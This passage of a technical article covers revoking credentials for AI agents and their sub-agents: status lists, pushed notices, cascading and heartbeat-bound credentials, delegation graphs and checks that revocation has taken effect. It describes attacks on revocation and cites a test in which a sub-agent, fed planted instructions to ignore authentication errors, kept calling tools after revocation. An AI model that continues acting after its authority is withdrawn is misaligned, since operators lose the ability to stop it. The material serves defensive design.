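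An issuer may also pause, disable or delete a working stream after a period without activity from the gateway. Polling counts as activity but receiving pushed notices does not, so a gateway that only receives pushes could lose its stream unless it calls the issuer's management service from time to time. The framework requires the issuer to notify the gateway if it pauses or disables the stream, but not if it deletes the stream.

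Some gateways never receive a revocation notice because nobody registered them for that agent. An issuer may set up new streams to cover every subject or none. If it starts with none, each gateway has to add every agent whose revocation notices it needs. With four gateways, the library job would need 200 additions for sub-agents that exist for 20 minutes. Starting with every subject avoids this work, but the gateways then receive notices about agents that never call them.

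Operators often start extra copies of a gateway when traffic rises. A copy that starts at 10:30 has missed the 10:25 notice about sub-agent 17 and will accept the token until it expires at 11:00. The copies need to share their record of revoked tokens, or each new one needs to fetch a current status list before it takes any calls. A gateway that keeps its record only in memory has the same problem after a restart.

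Two products can both support Shared Signals and still have no event in common. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that break company policy, but a product doesn't have to support all three. The foundation named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters when it announced the final versions of the main specifications in September 2025, but that alone doesn't show that any of them sends or enforces notices about agents. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a service that sends session revocations when an employee's record changes. If the employee has left, such a notice ends the employee's own sessions, but an agent with a separate identity may keep running.

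The hardest gap to close is at outside services that receive no event stream from the company's issuer. If the coding agent calls one of them, the service will accept a self-contained token until it expires, so a short lifetime is probably the only limit the issuer can count on. South similarly says that OAuth works well within one organisation's systems but may fall short when agents cross between organisations.

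### False revocation as an attack

Anyone who can revoke an agent's credential can stop the agent. Lodderstedt and colleagues saw little danger of this in the OAuth revocation request, because an attacker needs both the program's identity and one of its tokens, and could do far more damage by using the token than by cancelling it. That is true of a thief who wants data, but it is less reassuring if the agent's job is to spot fraudulent payments, because an attacker might only want to switch it off for an hour.

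Global revocation is more dangerous because a single request can log a user out everywhere, and Parecki acknowledges that this creates a new way to deny service. Under his draft, the sender's credential should work only for revocation and only for users in the sender's own organisation. An identity provider should sign each request, name the exact address it is for, make it valid for about five minutes and give it an identifier that the issuer will not accept twice. A malicious application that receives such a request therefore can't replay it to another service. These measures do not help if an attacker takes over the security tool, though Parecki expects a run of revocations to stand out in the logs.

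A gateway that receives notices has similar protection against outsiders. It checks the signature against the issuer's published keys and confirms that the sender is the one it registered with. But a genuine sender can still send false notices. A gateway that accepts tokens from ten issuers should let each one revoke only the tokens it issued, or any partner could stop the company's own agents. One of the CAEP sample events shows a sender reporting on a subject from a different issuer, perhaps by oversight, so developers who follow the samples might miss this rule.

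When an old revocation notice arrives a second time, it changes nothing if it names a single token. But if it names an agent, a gateway might cut off the new token the agent received after the incident. The gateway can prevent this by ignoring duplicates and by applying each notice only to tokens issued before the revocation.

Attackers may also want to suppress a genuine revocation. In their June 2024 draft, Tulshibagwale and colleagues listed the malicious removal of a subject from a stream as a threat. An attacker who removes sub-agent 17 from a gateway's stream stops the gateway from receiving notice of its revocation. The right to change a stream therefore needs as much protection as the right to revoke.

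The easiest attack may need no stolen credentials. If a security tool automatically revokes any agent that reads a file containing planted instructions, an attacker can get all 50 sub-agents revoked by putting such a file in the shared code base, even if none of them obeys the instructions. The operator could have the tool suspend agents instead, or cap the number it can revoke before a person has to approve more. A cap also slows the response to a real emergency. At 20 agents a minute, the 2,000 agents with the faulty file-reading tool would take 100 minutes to stop, so an operator who sets a cap needs a separate, well-guarded way to revoke a whole class.

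### Compared with a fetched list

The table compares the methods for one gateway that serves the 50 sub-agents, each making one call a second.

| Method | Messages an hour | Exposure window | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection on every call | 180,000 | Usually under a second | Every call |
| Introspection with a 60-second cache | Up to 3,000 | Up to a minute | Which agents are active, roughly minute by minute |
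| Status list, as in the earlier example | 12 | Up to 17 minutes | That the gateway fetched the list |
| Pushed notices, tested every minute | About 120, plus one for each revocation | Seconds if the notice arrives | Which gateways are listening, and for which agents if they choose |

The list in the example is slow because the issuer publishes it only every 10 minutes. If the issuer published a new list at each revocation and gateways fetched it every minute, the window would be about a minute, the same as with cached introspection, but with 60 requests an hour instead of 3,000. The number of requests would stay at 60 even if the job had 5,000 sub-agents, although the list would grow. For a company's own gateways, a frequently fetched list is therefore usually the better choice unless a minute is too long. Introspection is better for handles, which a gateway can't read by itself, and for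 a few high-risk calls such as payments.

Pushed notices revoke access fastest and with the least traffic, but only if they arrive, so they need a backstop such as a short token lifetime. With 15-minute tokens, sub-agent 17 loses access within seconds if the notice reaches the gateway, and within 15 minutes, plus clock error, if it doesn't. Microsoft's 28-hour tokens make it much more important that every notice arrives.

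## Revoking an agent together with its sub-agents

A status list or a pushed notice revokes only the credentials it names. Suppose the operator of the library job revokes the coding agent's token at 10:25 because the agent has started writing insecure code. The gateway may reject that token within a second, but the 50 sub-agents can keep committing the insecure changes with their own tokens. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat a delegated agent's ability to continue after its parent changes the plan as one of the basic difficulties of agent workflows.

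### Tokens that the issuer signs separately

Token exchange is OAuth's standard way to get a narrower token for another party. The coding agent sends the issuer its own token, specifies what the new one should allow, and receives a separate token to pass on. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define this as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens. They accept that passing a revocation from one token to the other may be desirable, but leave each deployment to arrange it. An issuer can also include a refresh token, which lets the new token's holder keep working after the original credential becomes invalid.

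This gap also helps thieves. If the issuer doesn't authenticate the program that requests an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for new ones, which keep working after the stolen token is revoked.

An issuer can close the gap by recording which token came from which. Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange*, the documentation for its identity platform, describes a server on which revoking a token also invalidates every token derived from it, but no others. *xChk* (2026) describes a production service that, when somebody deletes a parent agent, works through the tree and revokes every descendant's API key. Both can find the descendants because they issued all the credentials. Gateways that check tokens locally still need a list or a notice to learn that a token has been revoked.

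### Tokens that an agent narrows by itself

An agent can also make its sub-agents' tokens without contacting the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a type of token that allows this. It relies on a keyed hash, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute:

1. The issuer picks an identifier for the token and hashes it with a secret key. It gives the coding agent the identifier and the resulting code.
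2. The coding agent writes a restriction, such as "directory 17 only", and hashes it, using the first code as the key. It passes the identifier, the restriction and the new code to sub-agent 17.
3. Sub-agent 17 can add further restrictions in the same way. It cannot remove the first one, because it never received the first code and cannot work backwards to it.
4. A gateway that shares the issuer's secret key repeats the whole calculation and compares the final code.

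*CAPMAS* (2026) applies macaroons to multi-agent systems. Each delegation creates a separate copy of the token, so an orchestrator can give one agent a token for the projects service and then use its own broader token to make another for a human-resources agent.

The issuer has no record of any of these copies. If sub-agent 17 makes narrower tokens for three helpers and then misbehaves, the helpers' tokens still pass the gateway's calculation even after the issuer deletes sub-agent 17 from its register. The issuer can revoke only the original identifier, which all 51 tokens in the job contain. Revoking it stops every agent in the job, but only at gateways that check the identifier's status.

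Biscuit, a more recent design of the same kind, gives the issuer more choice. A holder narrows a token by adding a block, and Biscuit's library, published on docs.rs, returns a separate revocation identifier for each block. The helpers' tokens contain sub-agent 17's block, so rejecting that block's identifier stops only sub-agent 17 and its helpers. But the issuer has to find out the identifier first, and the obvious source, a gateway's log, has no entry until the sub-agent makes a call.

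### A request that revokes the whole tree

In April 2026, Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, proposed a standard request for cascading revocation, meaning the revocation of an agent and its descendants together. An operator sends the issuer these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier (required) | The agent to revoke |
| Reason (required) | A code and a description |
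| Cascade depth (required) | 0 for this agent only, −1 for all its descendants |
| Context (recommended) | Who made the request, and from where |
| Duration (optional) | Seconds of suspension; without it, the revocation is permanent |
| Permissions to remove or keep (optional) | Allows the issuer to narrow access instead of ending it |

The issuer replies with a list of the agents it revoked and any failures, so the operator would at least know which agents the issuer had found. The OAuth revocation request returns no such details. In the sample reply, the issuer has revoked one agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens, and sent out 15 events.

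The proposal leaves out most of what an issuer would need to build it. It doesn't define how the issuer records which agent created which, and token exchange doesn't provide that record either. It also doesn't define the events or their recipients, so a reply of "completed" can't guarantee that every gateway has stopped accepting the tokens. Its security considerations section reads "TBD", although one request with a depth of −1 could stop every agent in a company.

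The issuer should also bar the coding agent from creating sub-agents before it searches for the agent's descendants. Otherwise, a sub-agent created between the search and the bar would escape revocation. A retry could mislead an operator who never received the first reply. In the sample error, the issuer rejects a request to revoke an agent that it has already revoked, and the operator could mistake this rejection for a failed revocation.

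The draft was an individual submission and expired on 29 October 2026. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that OAuth still had no standard way to revoke everything connected with a task. In its example, a user tells her assistant to cancel a picnic, which should end the permissions for the picnic and no others. To offer this, an application would have to keep its own record of which tokens belonged to which task.

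### Checking the ancestors instead

A gateway can get the same result without a cascade if it checks the agent's ancestors as well as the agent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests that every token include a reference to its parent, so that the service can follow the chain to the top. For example, if a user revokes a travel-planning agent's token, an airline that follows the chain from the flight-booking agent's token will find the revocation and refuse the booking. Revocation then works at any level of the tree, but the delay grows with the depth.

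In the library job the chain has three links: the developer's grant, the coding agent's token and the sub-agent's token. Checking all three with the issuer on every call would take 540,000 requests an hour instead of 180,000. If each request takes 20 milliseconds and the gateway makes them one after another, every call waits 60 milliseconds. Caching removes most of the extra load, because the 50 sub-agents share their ancestors. With a 60-second cache, the gateway makes at most 3,000 requests an hour about the sub-agents and 120 about the two ancestors.

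The check takes even less work with a status list. If each token contained its ancestors' positions as well as its own, the gateway would read three bits from lists it already had. The issuer could stop all 51 agents by changing the coding agent's bit, without searching for descendants. The standard status field holds only the token's own position, so the issuer and the gateways would have to agree on an extra field.

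Chains that cross company boundaries are harder to check, because each ancestor may have a different issuer. If three issuers are each down 0.1 per cent of the time, at different times, a gateway that fails closed and has no cached answers rejects valid agents for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine hours with one issuer.

### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

All of these methods need a message about the revocation to reach the gateway. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) instead proposes that a sub-agent can use its credential only while its parent keeps sending signed proof that the parent is still running. If the parent stops, the sub-agent can no longer use its credential, even if the gateway receives no revocation message.

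Each agent has a private identity key. From this it computes a second key pair, used only to sign heartbeats, and a derivation key, used only to create keys for its children. The scheme works like this:

1. The coding agent computes a private key for sub-agent 17 from its own derivation key and the sub-agent's identifier, using a method that Bitcoin wallets use to make many keys from one. Sub-agent 17's credential contains the matching public key. It also contains a hash of the coding agent's public heartbeat key and the sub-agent's identifier, which ties the credential to that parent.
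2. Every 10 seconds the coding agent signs a heartbeat. It divides the time by 10 and rounds down to get an interval number, hashes that number with its public heartbeat key, and signs the hash. It sends the same 168-byte message to all 50 sub-agents.
3. When sub-agent 17 makes a call, the gateway sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat's interval number and signature, and returns the result with its credential.
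4. The gateway checks that the heartbeat is no more than three intervals old and that its signature matches the coding agent's public heartbeat key. It then checks that the hash in the credential matches that key and the sub-agent's identifier, and that the sub-agent's own signature is valid.

The gateway needs only a clock and a stored copy of the coding agent's public heartbeat key. A thief who copies sub-agent 17's credential cannot use it without the sub-agent's private key and a recent heartbeat.

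The algorithm as printed omits some checks that a gateway needs, including verifying a signature on the credential itself. Anyone could compute the hash that ties a credential to its parent, because both inputs are public. An outsider who obtained a current heartbeat could then forge a credential for an extra sub-agent. Deochake's OAuth version prevents this because the credential is a signed token that the gateway verifies first.

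The printed algorithm also does not reject heartbeats dated in the future, though Deochake's tests do. A parent can announce an orderly shutdown with a signed heartbeat that has the largest possible interval number, and a gateway that followed the printed steps literally could treat that message as fresh forever.

The printed check covers only the direct parent. If the operator stops the coding agent but a hijacked sub-agent keeps signing heartbeats for its own helpers, the gateway will reject the helpers only if it also checks the coding agent's heartbeat. Deochake states that the number of signature checks grows with the depth of the tree, which suggests that the full scheme also checks agents above the direct parent. The extra checks add little time, since checking one heartbeat took 0.08 milliseconds.

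### Why the window is 40 seconds

The exposure window depends on when the parent stops relative to its last heartbeat. Suppose the coding agent signs a heartbeat at 10:25:00 and the operator stops it one second later. The gateway counts in whole intervals and accepts a difference of up to three, so it still accepts that heartbeat at 10:25:39. At 10:25:40 the difference becomes four and the gateway rejects it, 39 seconds after the operator acted. If the operator had stopped the agent at 10:25:09, just before the next heartbeat, the window would have been 31 seconds. In general,

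exposure window ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of 10 seconds and accurate clocks, the 50 sub-agents could keep making calls for up to 40 seconds. At one call a second each, they could make up to 2,000 calls in that time.

Clock errors matter far more here than with hour-long tokens. A gateway whose clock is 30 seconds slow may accept an orphaned sub-agent for 70 seconds. It will also reject a healthy parent's new heartbeats at first, because they appear to come from the future. If the clock is 50 seconds fast, every heartbeat looks too old, so the gateway rejects every agent. Gateways would need clocks accurate to a few seconds, whereas the earlier examples allowed an error of two minutes.

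### What the tests found

Deochake ran five sub-agents on GPT-4o-mini and shut down their parent while they were making tool calls. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the sub-agents made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeat credentials, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

The two totals are not a fair measure of the difference. The sub-agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so the one-hour tokens would have allowed roughly 14,000 calls if the test had run for the full hour. The heartbeat test used faster settings, with a limit of 20 seconds. At the recommended 40 seconds, the sub-agents could have made about 160 calls. The useful result is that the calls stopped within the predicted time.

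Another test used 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the top agent, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds, again under a 20-second limit. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the predicted maximum of 8, but Deochake counted this as a pass. A delay in the test's checks may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

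Deochake also gave a sub-agent planted instructions to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. The sub-agent made 20 calls after revocation when restrained only by a guardrail, but all ten of its attempts failed when it used heartbeat credentials. Any gateway that rejected the revoked credential would have produced the same result, so this test supports enforcing revocation outside the model more than it supports heartbeats in particular.

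The main risk for honest agents is a lost heartbeat. In a simulation of 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals, gateways rejected 0.15 per cent of legitimate attempts when 10 per cent of heartbeats were lost at random, and 1.24 per cent when 30 per cent were lost. Gateways reject a sub-agent that already has a heartbeat only after it misses four in a row, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance at 10 per cent loss. These cases make up only 0.01 percentage points of the 0.15, so most of the rejected sub-agents had probably not yet received their first heartbeat. If so, the coding agent could prevent most false rejections by sending the current heartbeat with each new credential.

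Random loss is also less disruptive than an outage. All 50 sub-agents stop if the coding agent crashes, exits before they finish, or loses its network connection for more than 40 seconds. One remedy is to sign heartbeats for the next few intervals in advance. A buffer of three intervals reduced false rejections at 10 per cent loss to 0.01 per cent. But the sub-agents can use those heartbeats after the parent has stopped, which lengthens the window from 40 to 70 seconds. Deochake acknowledges this trade-off in one passage but says in another that the buffer does not reduce safety.

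### How large the improvement is

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which compares the 40-second window with a one-hour token that nobody can revoke. Other comparisons give smaller gains:

| Alternative | Longest window, before clock error | Ratio to 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, expiry only | 3,600 seconds | 90 |
| Status list published every 10 minutes and cached for 5 | 900 seconds | 22.5 |
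| Five-minute certificate | 300 seconds | 7.5 |
| Status list published at each revocation and fetched every minute | 60 seconds | 1.5 |

Deochake's own figures for status lists are less favourable. They give a window of up to 3,600 seconds when the gateway can reach the list, assuming it caches the list for an hour, and a longer one when it cannot, assuming it fails open. Elsewhere the same paper gives the window as seconds to minutes, which is closer to what a well-configured gateway achieves. It also states that OAuth's online check fails open when the issuer is unreachable, although the standard leaves that decision to the operator.

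Heartbeats let a gateway that has lost contact with the issuer keep accepting the sub-agents of a running parent and still reject orphans within 40 seconds. In the same situation, a gateway that depends on a list or an online check must either accept revoked agents or soon reject everyone. The operator must be able to reach the parent, though, because a hijacked coding agent will keep signing heartbeats until somebody stops it. Heartbeats also avoid the renewal load of very short-lived tokens, since one signature every 10 seconds serves all 50 sub-agents.

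### Stolen keys and borrowed heartbeats

If a thief copies the coding agent's private heartbeat key, stopping the agent doesn't cut off its sub-agents, because the thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely and every sub-agent that receives them keeps its access. The operator then has to tell each gateway to stop trusting the public heartbeat key, so revocation again depends on messages arriving. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts that heartbeats achieve cascading revocation, but only under these assumptions about keys and timing.

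Deochake's suggested settings make this case worse. They let tokens last 24 hours, on the grounds that the heartbeat controls access. If a thief has the heartbeat key and the gateways aren't notified of the theft, sub-agents' tokens can keep working for a day instead of an hour.

Deochake's remedy is to keep the heartbeat key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware from which software cannot copy it. The identity key needs the same protection because the heartbeat key is computed from it. The derivation key is also computed from the identity key, so a thief with the identity key could calculate the private keys of all 50 sub-agents.

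Heartbeats are also a poor way to stop a single sub-agent. In Deochake's method, the parent leaves that sub-agent out when it sends the next heartbeat. But every sub-agent receives the same heartbeat, and nothing in it identifies the intended recipient. If sub-agent 17 is hijacked, it can get the current heartbeat from any of its 49 siblings, and one of the proposed delivery methods has agents forward heartbeats to each other. To stop sub-agent 17 alone, the issuer should also revoke its credential through a status list or a notice.

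### Sub-agents with more than one parent

Heartbeats and cascades both treat the agents as a tree in which each has a single parent. Suppose instead that the coding agent and a separate release agent both ask a review agent to check code for security flaws, and the review agent delegates some of that work to a test runner. If the operator ends the coding agent's delegation with a cascade, the review agent and the test runner lose their access, and the release agent's work stops too. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection to cascades, and adds that they can still miss work that an agent has already handed to something outside the tree.

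Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking the delegation rather than the agent. They draw the delegations as a graph, with an edge from each parent to each child. The edges start at roots, which are the parties that verifiers already trust. An agent has authority as long as at least one path of unrevoked edges leads to it from a root. If *G* is the graph and *e* the revoked edge, the agents that should lose their authority are

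reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

The sub-agents to revoke are those that a root could reach before the revocation but cannot reach after it. Software can find them by tracing the delegation graph once with the revoked edge and once without it.

| Delegations revoked | Agents that should lose authority | Agents that a cascade revokes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent to review agent | None | Review agent, test runner |
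| Release agent to review agent | None | Review agent, test runner |
| Both | Review agent, test runner | Review agent, test runner |

The last row shows an easy mistake to make in software. If the issuer receives the two revocations together but computes each one against the original graph, it gets "none" both times and revokes nobody. It has to remove both edges before tracing the graph. In tests on random graphs, Liu, Yu and Jiang found that handling revocations one at a time missed at least one agent in 21 per cent of cases.

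A cascade can also revoke too little. If the test runner belongs to another company, a cascade that covers only the first company's agents stops at the review agent, and the test runner keeps its access.

VERA requires two signatures for each delegation so that other companies can check a revocation without asking a central server. The parent's organisation signs the delegation, and the child's organisation signs a full list of the delegations that the child has accepted. The issuer therefore can't make the review agent look cut off by leaving out the release agent's delegation. Verifying the evidence for 2,000 agents took a median of 0.46 seconds. A gateway does this when a revocation arrives, not on every call.

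Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA on their own workflows, built with LangGraph, a popular framework for systems of agents. In 320 cases they withdrew one delegation from an agent that had another parent. VERA kept the shared agent working every time, while cascading revocation revoked it every time. These results follow from how the two methods are defined, so they confirm that the software works but don't indicate how often the problem arises. Of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 included a shared agent.

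Evidence about other people's software is more limited. Among 47 graphs extracted from 28 open-source applications, 31 included an agent or step with more than one parent. But the researchers could test revocation on only 18, because the others contained loops. The graphs were also extracted from source code, so they show possible routes rather than actual grants of authority.

VERA's rule is right only if either parent alone may authorise the review agent, so a company that requires both to approve would need a different rule. The calculation also has to be done separately for each permission. If the coding agent gave the review agent access to one code base and the release agent gave it access to another, revoking the coding agent's delegation should end access to the first code base only.

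How much to revoke also depends on the reason. Suppose the operator revokes the coding agent's delegation because planted instructions have hijacked the agent. It may have passed those instructions on to the review agent, which VERA leaves running for the release agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang recommend revoking the agent itself, rather than a single delegation, when its key has been stolen. The same probably applies to an agent that may have been hijacked.

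Tracing the current graph can also restore access by accident. If the operator revokes the developer's grant to the coding agent, repairs the agent and authorises it again, the agent's old delegations connect to a root once more because they were never revoked. All 50 old sub-agents then regain their authority if their tokens have not expired. An issuer can avoid this by revoking the old delegations along with the grant. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* cites a separate system, Residual Auth, to show that correct revocation depends on the history of authorisations and not only on the current graph.

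A company can avoid much of the graph calculation by issuing a separate credential for each delegation. The review agent would then hold one credential from the coding agent and another from the release agent, and a cascade could revoke the first without affecting the second. Heartbeat credentials work this way, because each one is tied to a single parent, and so do the separate copies in *CAPMAS*. But the number of credentials grows quickly. If ten agents use the review agent and it uses five helpers, the review agent and its helpers need ten credentials each, or 60 in total. The review agent also has to use the right credential for each task. If hijacked, it could finish the coding agent's work with the release agent's credential.

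## Confirming that a revocation has taken effect

After revoking a hijacked agent's credential, an operator usually wants to restore the files the agent damaged or restart the job. Neither is safe while the credential still works somewhere, and the operator can't rule that out from the issuer's reports. An issuer that ends all of a user's tokens can send a notice of completion, but the notice covers only the issuer's records, not whether gateways still accept the tokens.

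Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, define completion by what happens at the gateways and beyond them. In their setting, an issuer pushes notices to a few receivers, and each receiver stores them and passes them on to several gateways. They divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer commit | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No gateway knows about it |
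| C1, queueing | The issuer has queued a signed notice | The notice may never leave |
| C2, transport acknowledgement | The receiver has confirmed that the notice arrived | The receiver may not have stored it |
| C3, storage | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | The gateways may not have it |
| C4, enforcement | Every gateway has stored the denial and returned a receipt | Work that a gateway let through earlier may still be running |
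| C5, no further effects | Nothing that came through those gateways has taken effect during a set period | Later calls, and gateways missing from the list |

A revocation is complete if the issuer has recorded it and the last two stages hold for every gateway. Stages C1 to C3 only show progress.

The operator must decide in advance which gateways to include, which calls to watch and how long to observe, and the verdict covers nothing else. A verdict of "complete" does not apply to a new copy of a gateway that starts after the operator has drawn up the list of gateways.

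### Why a stored notice is not enough

Suppose a monitoring program sees everything up to stage C3 of the revocation of sub-agent 17. In one case, the receiver stores the notice and passes it to all its gateways, which reject every further call. In another, the receiver stores the same notice, but its connection to one gateway fails, and that gateway lets sub-agent 17 commit another file. The program has the same evidence in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and either "complete" or "not complete" would be wrong in one of them. Better monitoring of the issuer and the receiver cannot help, because the two cases differ only at the gateway.

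Liu, Yu and Zhang acknowledge an exception to this argument, in which the operator replaces the missing evidence with a stronger assumption about timing or about gateways that fail closed. Expiry is one way to do this. If the issuer refuses renewal and every gateway checks expiry on each call, the operator needs no receipts and can wait until the token's lifetime and the allowance for clock error have run out.

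### A receiver cut off from its gateways

Liu, Yu and Zhang tested the second case on 16 rented cloud machines. The issuer was Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server. Receivers A and B each served four of the eight gateways. The researchers counted new files and rows directly in the file store and database behind the gateways, rather than relying on the gateways' own logs.

Each trial started a session, revoked it and then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Any call that a gateway admitted would write one file or one database row. The trials came in three versions:

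- In the normal version, all eight gateways received the revocation and rejected all 225 calls.
- In the faulty version, a firewall rule on receiver B blocked its messages to its four gateways and nothing else. Receiver B still acknowledged and stored the notice. Its gateways admitted all 112 calls that reached them, and all 112 took effect. Receiver A's gateways rejected the other 113.
- In the recovery version, the researchers removed the rule, receiver B's gateways returned their receipts, and all eight rejected every call again.

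They ran the faulty version 30 times, then built a second set of 16 machines and ran it another 30 times. Every run gave 112 effects out of 225 calls, or 49.78 per cent.

The layout of the test fixed that percentage in advance, because calls went to the gateways in rotation and receiver B owned half of the gateways. If it had owned only one, the figure would have been 28 out of 225, or about 12 per cent. The 60 identical runs show that a gateway can keep accepting a credential after every stage up to storage has reported successful delivery. They don't measure how often this happens in real systems, because the researchers caused the fault themselves. A test with a different policy engine gave the same 112 effects, so a defect in the original gateway software is an unlikely explanation, though that test ran on one machine.

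A replayed list of calls stays the same when a call is refused, so the researchers also tested a live agent. The agent came from MCPMark, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, and ran on the small model GPT-4.1 mini. The test revoked the agent's session after its first tool call, before it saw the result, and then waited until both receivers had the notice.

| | Normal enforcement | One receiver cut off from its gateways |
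|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with calls after the revocation | 17 | 18 |
| Calls after the revocation | 31, all rejected | 344, all admitted |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls comes mostly from the agent's behaviour. An agent that met refusals gave up after about two calls, while one that met none made about 19. Fewer than half of the admitted calls changed anything, and two of the 18 runs changed nothing. Only 4 of the 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, passed the benchmark's own check, so the test is better evidence about attempted writes than about agents that do their jobs well.

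### Collecting receipts

To apply their definition, Liu, Yu and Zhang built a monitor that collects the gateways' receipts and the observed effects. It gives one of four verdicts: complete within the stated limits, partly enforced, undecided for lack of evidence, or violated. If an effect occurs after the revocation, a receipt that arrives later cannot change "violated" to "complete".

They compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight scenarios, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treated a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it was wrong in the other seven, so it did no better than answering "complete" every time. A rule that required receipts from all the gateways was wrong in five. The monitor made no mistakes, but the researchers had written the scenarios to test it, so the result is a check on the software and not an estimate of its accuracy elsewhere.

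The monitor could evaluate 1,024 gateways in under 8 milliseconds, but storing their receipts one at a time took 3.8 seconds. A larger company would need to store them in batches. The monitor also accepts the evidence for the first three stages without verifying it.

A missing receipt is useful only if someone then resends the notice. Keycloak treated a notice as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, so the receiver could not fetch it again by polling. The issuer would need to keep each notice pending until the gateways' receipts arrive, or the gateways would need another source.

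The researchers simulated such a source with 1,000 gateways. When they blocked the notices to a fifth of the gateways, a scheme in which gateways also passed notices to each other let through 0.9 calls per gateway after the revocation, compared with 51 when gateways polled a log. The scheme used eight messages per gateway, and polling used six. When they blocked half, the scheme still let through only 1.7 calls per gateway, but they reported a failure because its 9.5 messages exceeded the limit of 8.1 they had chosen beforehand. An operator might gladly accept the extra 1.4 messages.

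### Work that no longer consults the credential

Receipts from every gateway don't show that everything the agent started has stopped, because a gateway checks a token only when a call arrives. Before 10:25 the coding agent may have queued a test job, scheduled a nightly clean-up, reserved cloud machines, or registered a webhook, which is an address that another service calls when something happens. The gateway checked the token when the agent set these up, but the service that later carries out the work may use its own credentials without checking the agent's token again.

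An operator can try to cancel the task, but the protocols that connect agents offer few guarantees that the work will stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several. In the Model Context Protocol, the recipient of a cancellation may ignore it and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the receiver tries to cancel but may not succeed, and an operator has to cancel tasks one by one. CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

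Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested the gap on three widely used systems by pausing work just after its approval, withdrawing the approval, and then letting the work continue:

- In Kubernetes, which manages containers, the paused request was to create a configuration object. After the deletion of the permission behind it, Kubernetes refused a new request of the same kind, but it completed the paused one in all 30 trials.
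- In NATS, a messaging system, a purge removed the stored messages and the counters fell to zero. A program that had already received a message still published its result, again in all 30 trials.
- In Kafka, which stores streams of messages, every server had applied the removal of a permission. A write that Kafka had approved earlier still went into the log.

The Kafka case poses the biggest problem for the six-stage definition, because every server had accurately confirmed the change. A system of gateways in the same state would have reached C4. Only observing the effects for long enough would reveal the late write.

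Two remedies worked in these tests. The first is for Kubernetes to check the permission again just before it stores the object. This stopped all 30 late writes, although a tiny gap remains between the second check and the storage. The second is to report success only after the old work has finished. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a fence that labels each approved write with the current version of the permissions. A revocation closes that version to new writes, and the fence reports success only once every server has applied the change and the last old write is done. Unrelated writes can continue in the meantime. The full version of the fence reduced the test system's throughput by 15 to 19 per cent.

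These trials held the work at the worst possible moment. Santos-Grueiro chose the systems for variety and does not estimate how common the problem is. An approved write normally finishes in a fraction of a second, so the late Kafka write is probably rare. A job scheduled for tonight leaves a much longer gap, even without unusual timing.

### Root-scoped quiescence

A fence closes the gap at one provider, but an agent's unfinished work may be spread over several, with messages still in transit between them. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang define a stopping point for this case, called root-scoped quiescence. It is reached when the authority withdrawn from one root, the party at the top of a delegation chain, can no longer cause any new effect, though agents may go on working under other roots.

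Their main example is a remote worker that serves two roots. In the library job, this could be a test service that works for both the coding agent, under the developer's authority, and the release agent, under a release manager's. At 10:20 the coding agent reserves ten cloud machines and queues a message telling the test service to start them. At 10:25 the operator cancels the coding agent's task, gets a success reply, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. A minute later the test service reads the message and starts the machines.

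The operator could have prevented this by shutting down the test service, but that would also have stopped the release agent's tests, the same over-revocation that a cascade causes. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that stops only the coding agent's work. The times below are illustrative:

1. The issuer makes a cut. At 10:25:00 it retires version 1 of the developer's grant and refuses to issue or extend anything under it. In the same step it fixes the list of providers that work under the grant could reach, and the list of messages sent under it that nobody has yet accounted for. Here that list contains one message.
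2. Each provider puts up a fence, after which it rejects any effect that depends on version 1. The queue does so at 10:25:03 and the cloud provider at 10:25:05.
3. The providers account for the messages in transit. Each message on the list must have exactly one recorded end: a known recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
4. A verifier combines the providers' signed reports into one verdict.

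Suppose the test service reads the message at 10:25:02, just before the queue's fence. The message counts as accepted, and the test service must account for the work. When it tries to start the machines at 10:25:06, the cloud provider rejects the request. If it had tried at 10:25:04, the provider would have started the machines and would have to issue a receipt that names the start and places it before its own fence. The revocation procedure does not reverse the start, so somebody would have to shut the machines down separately.

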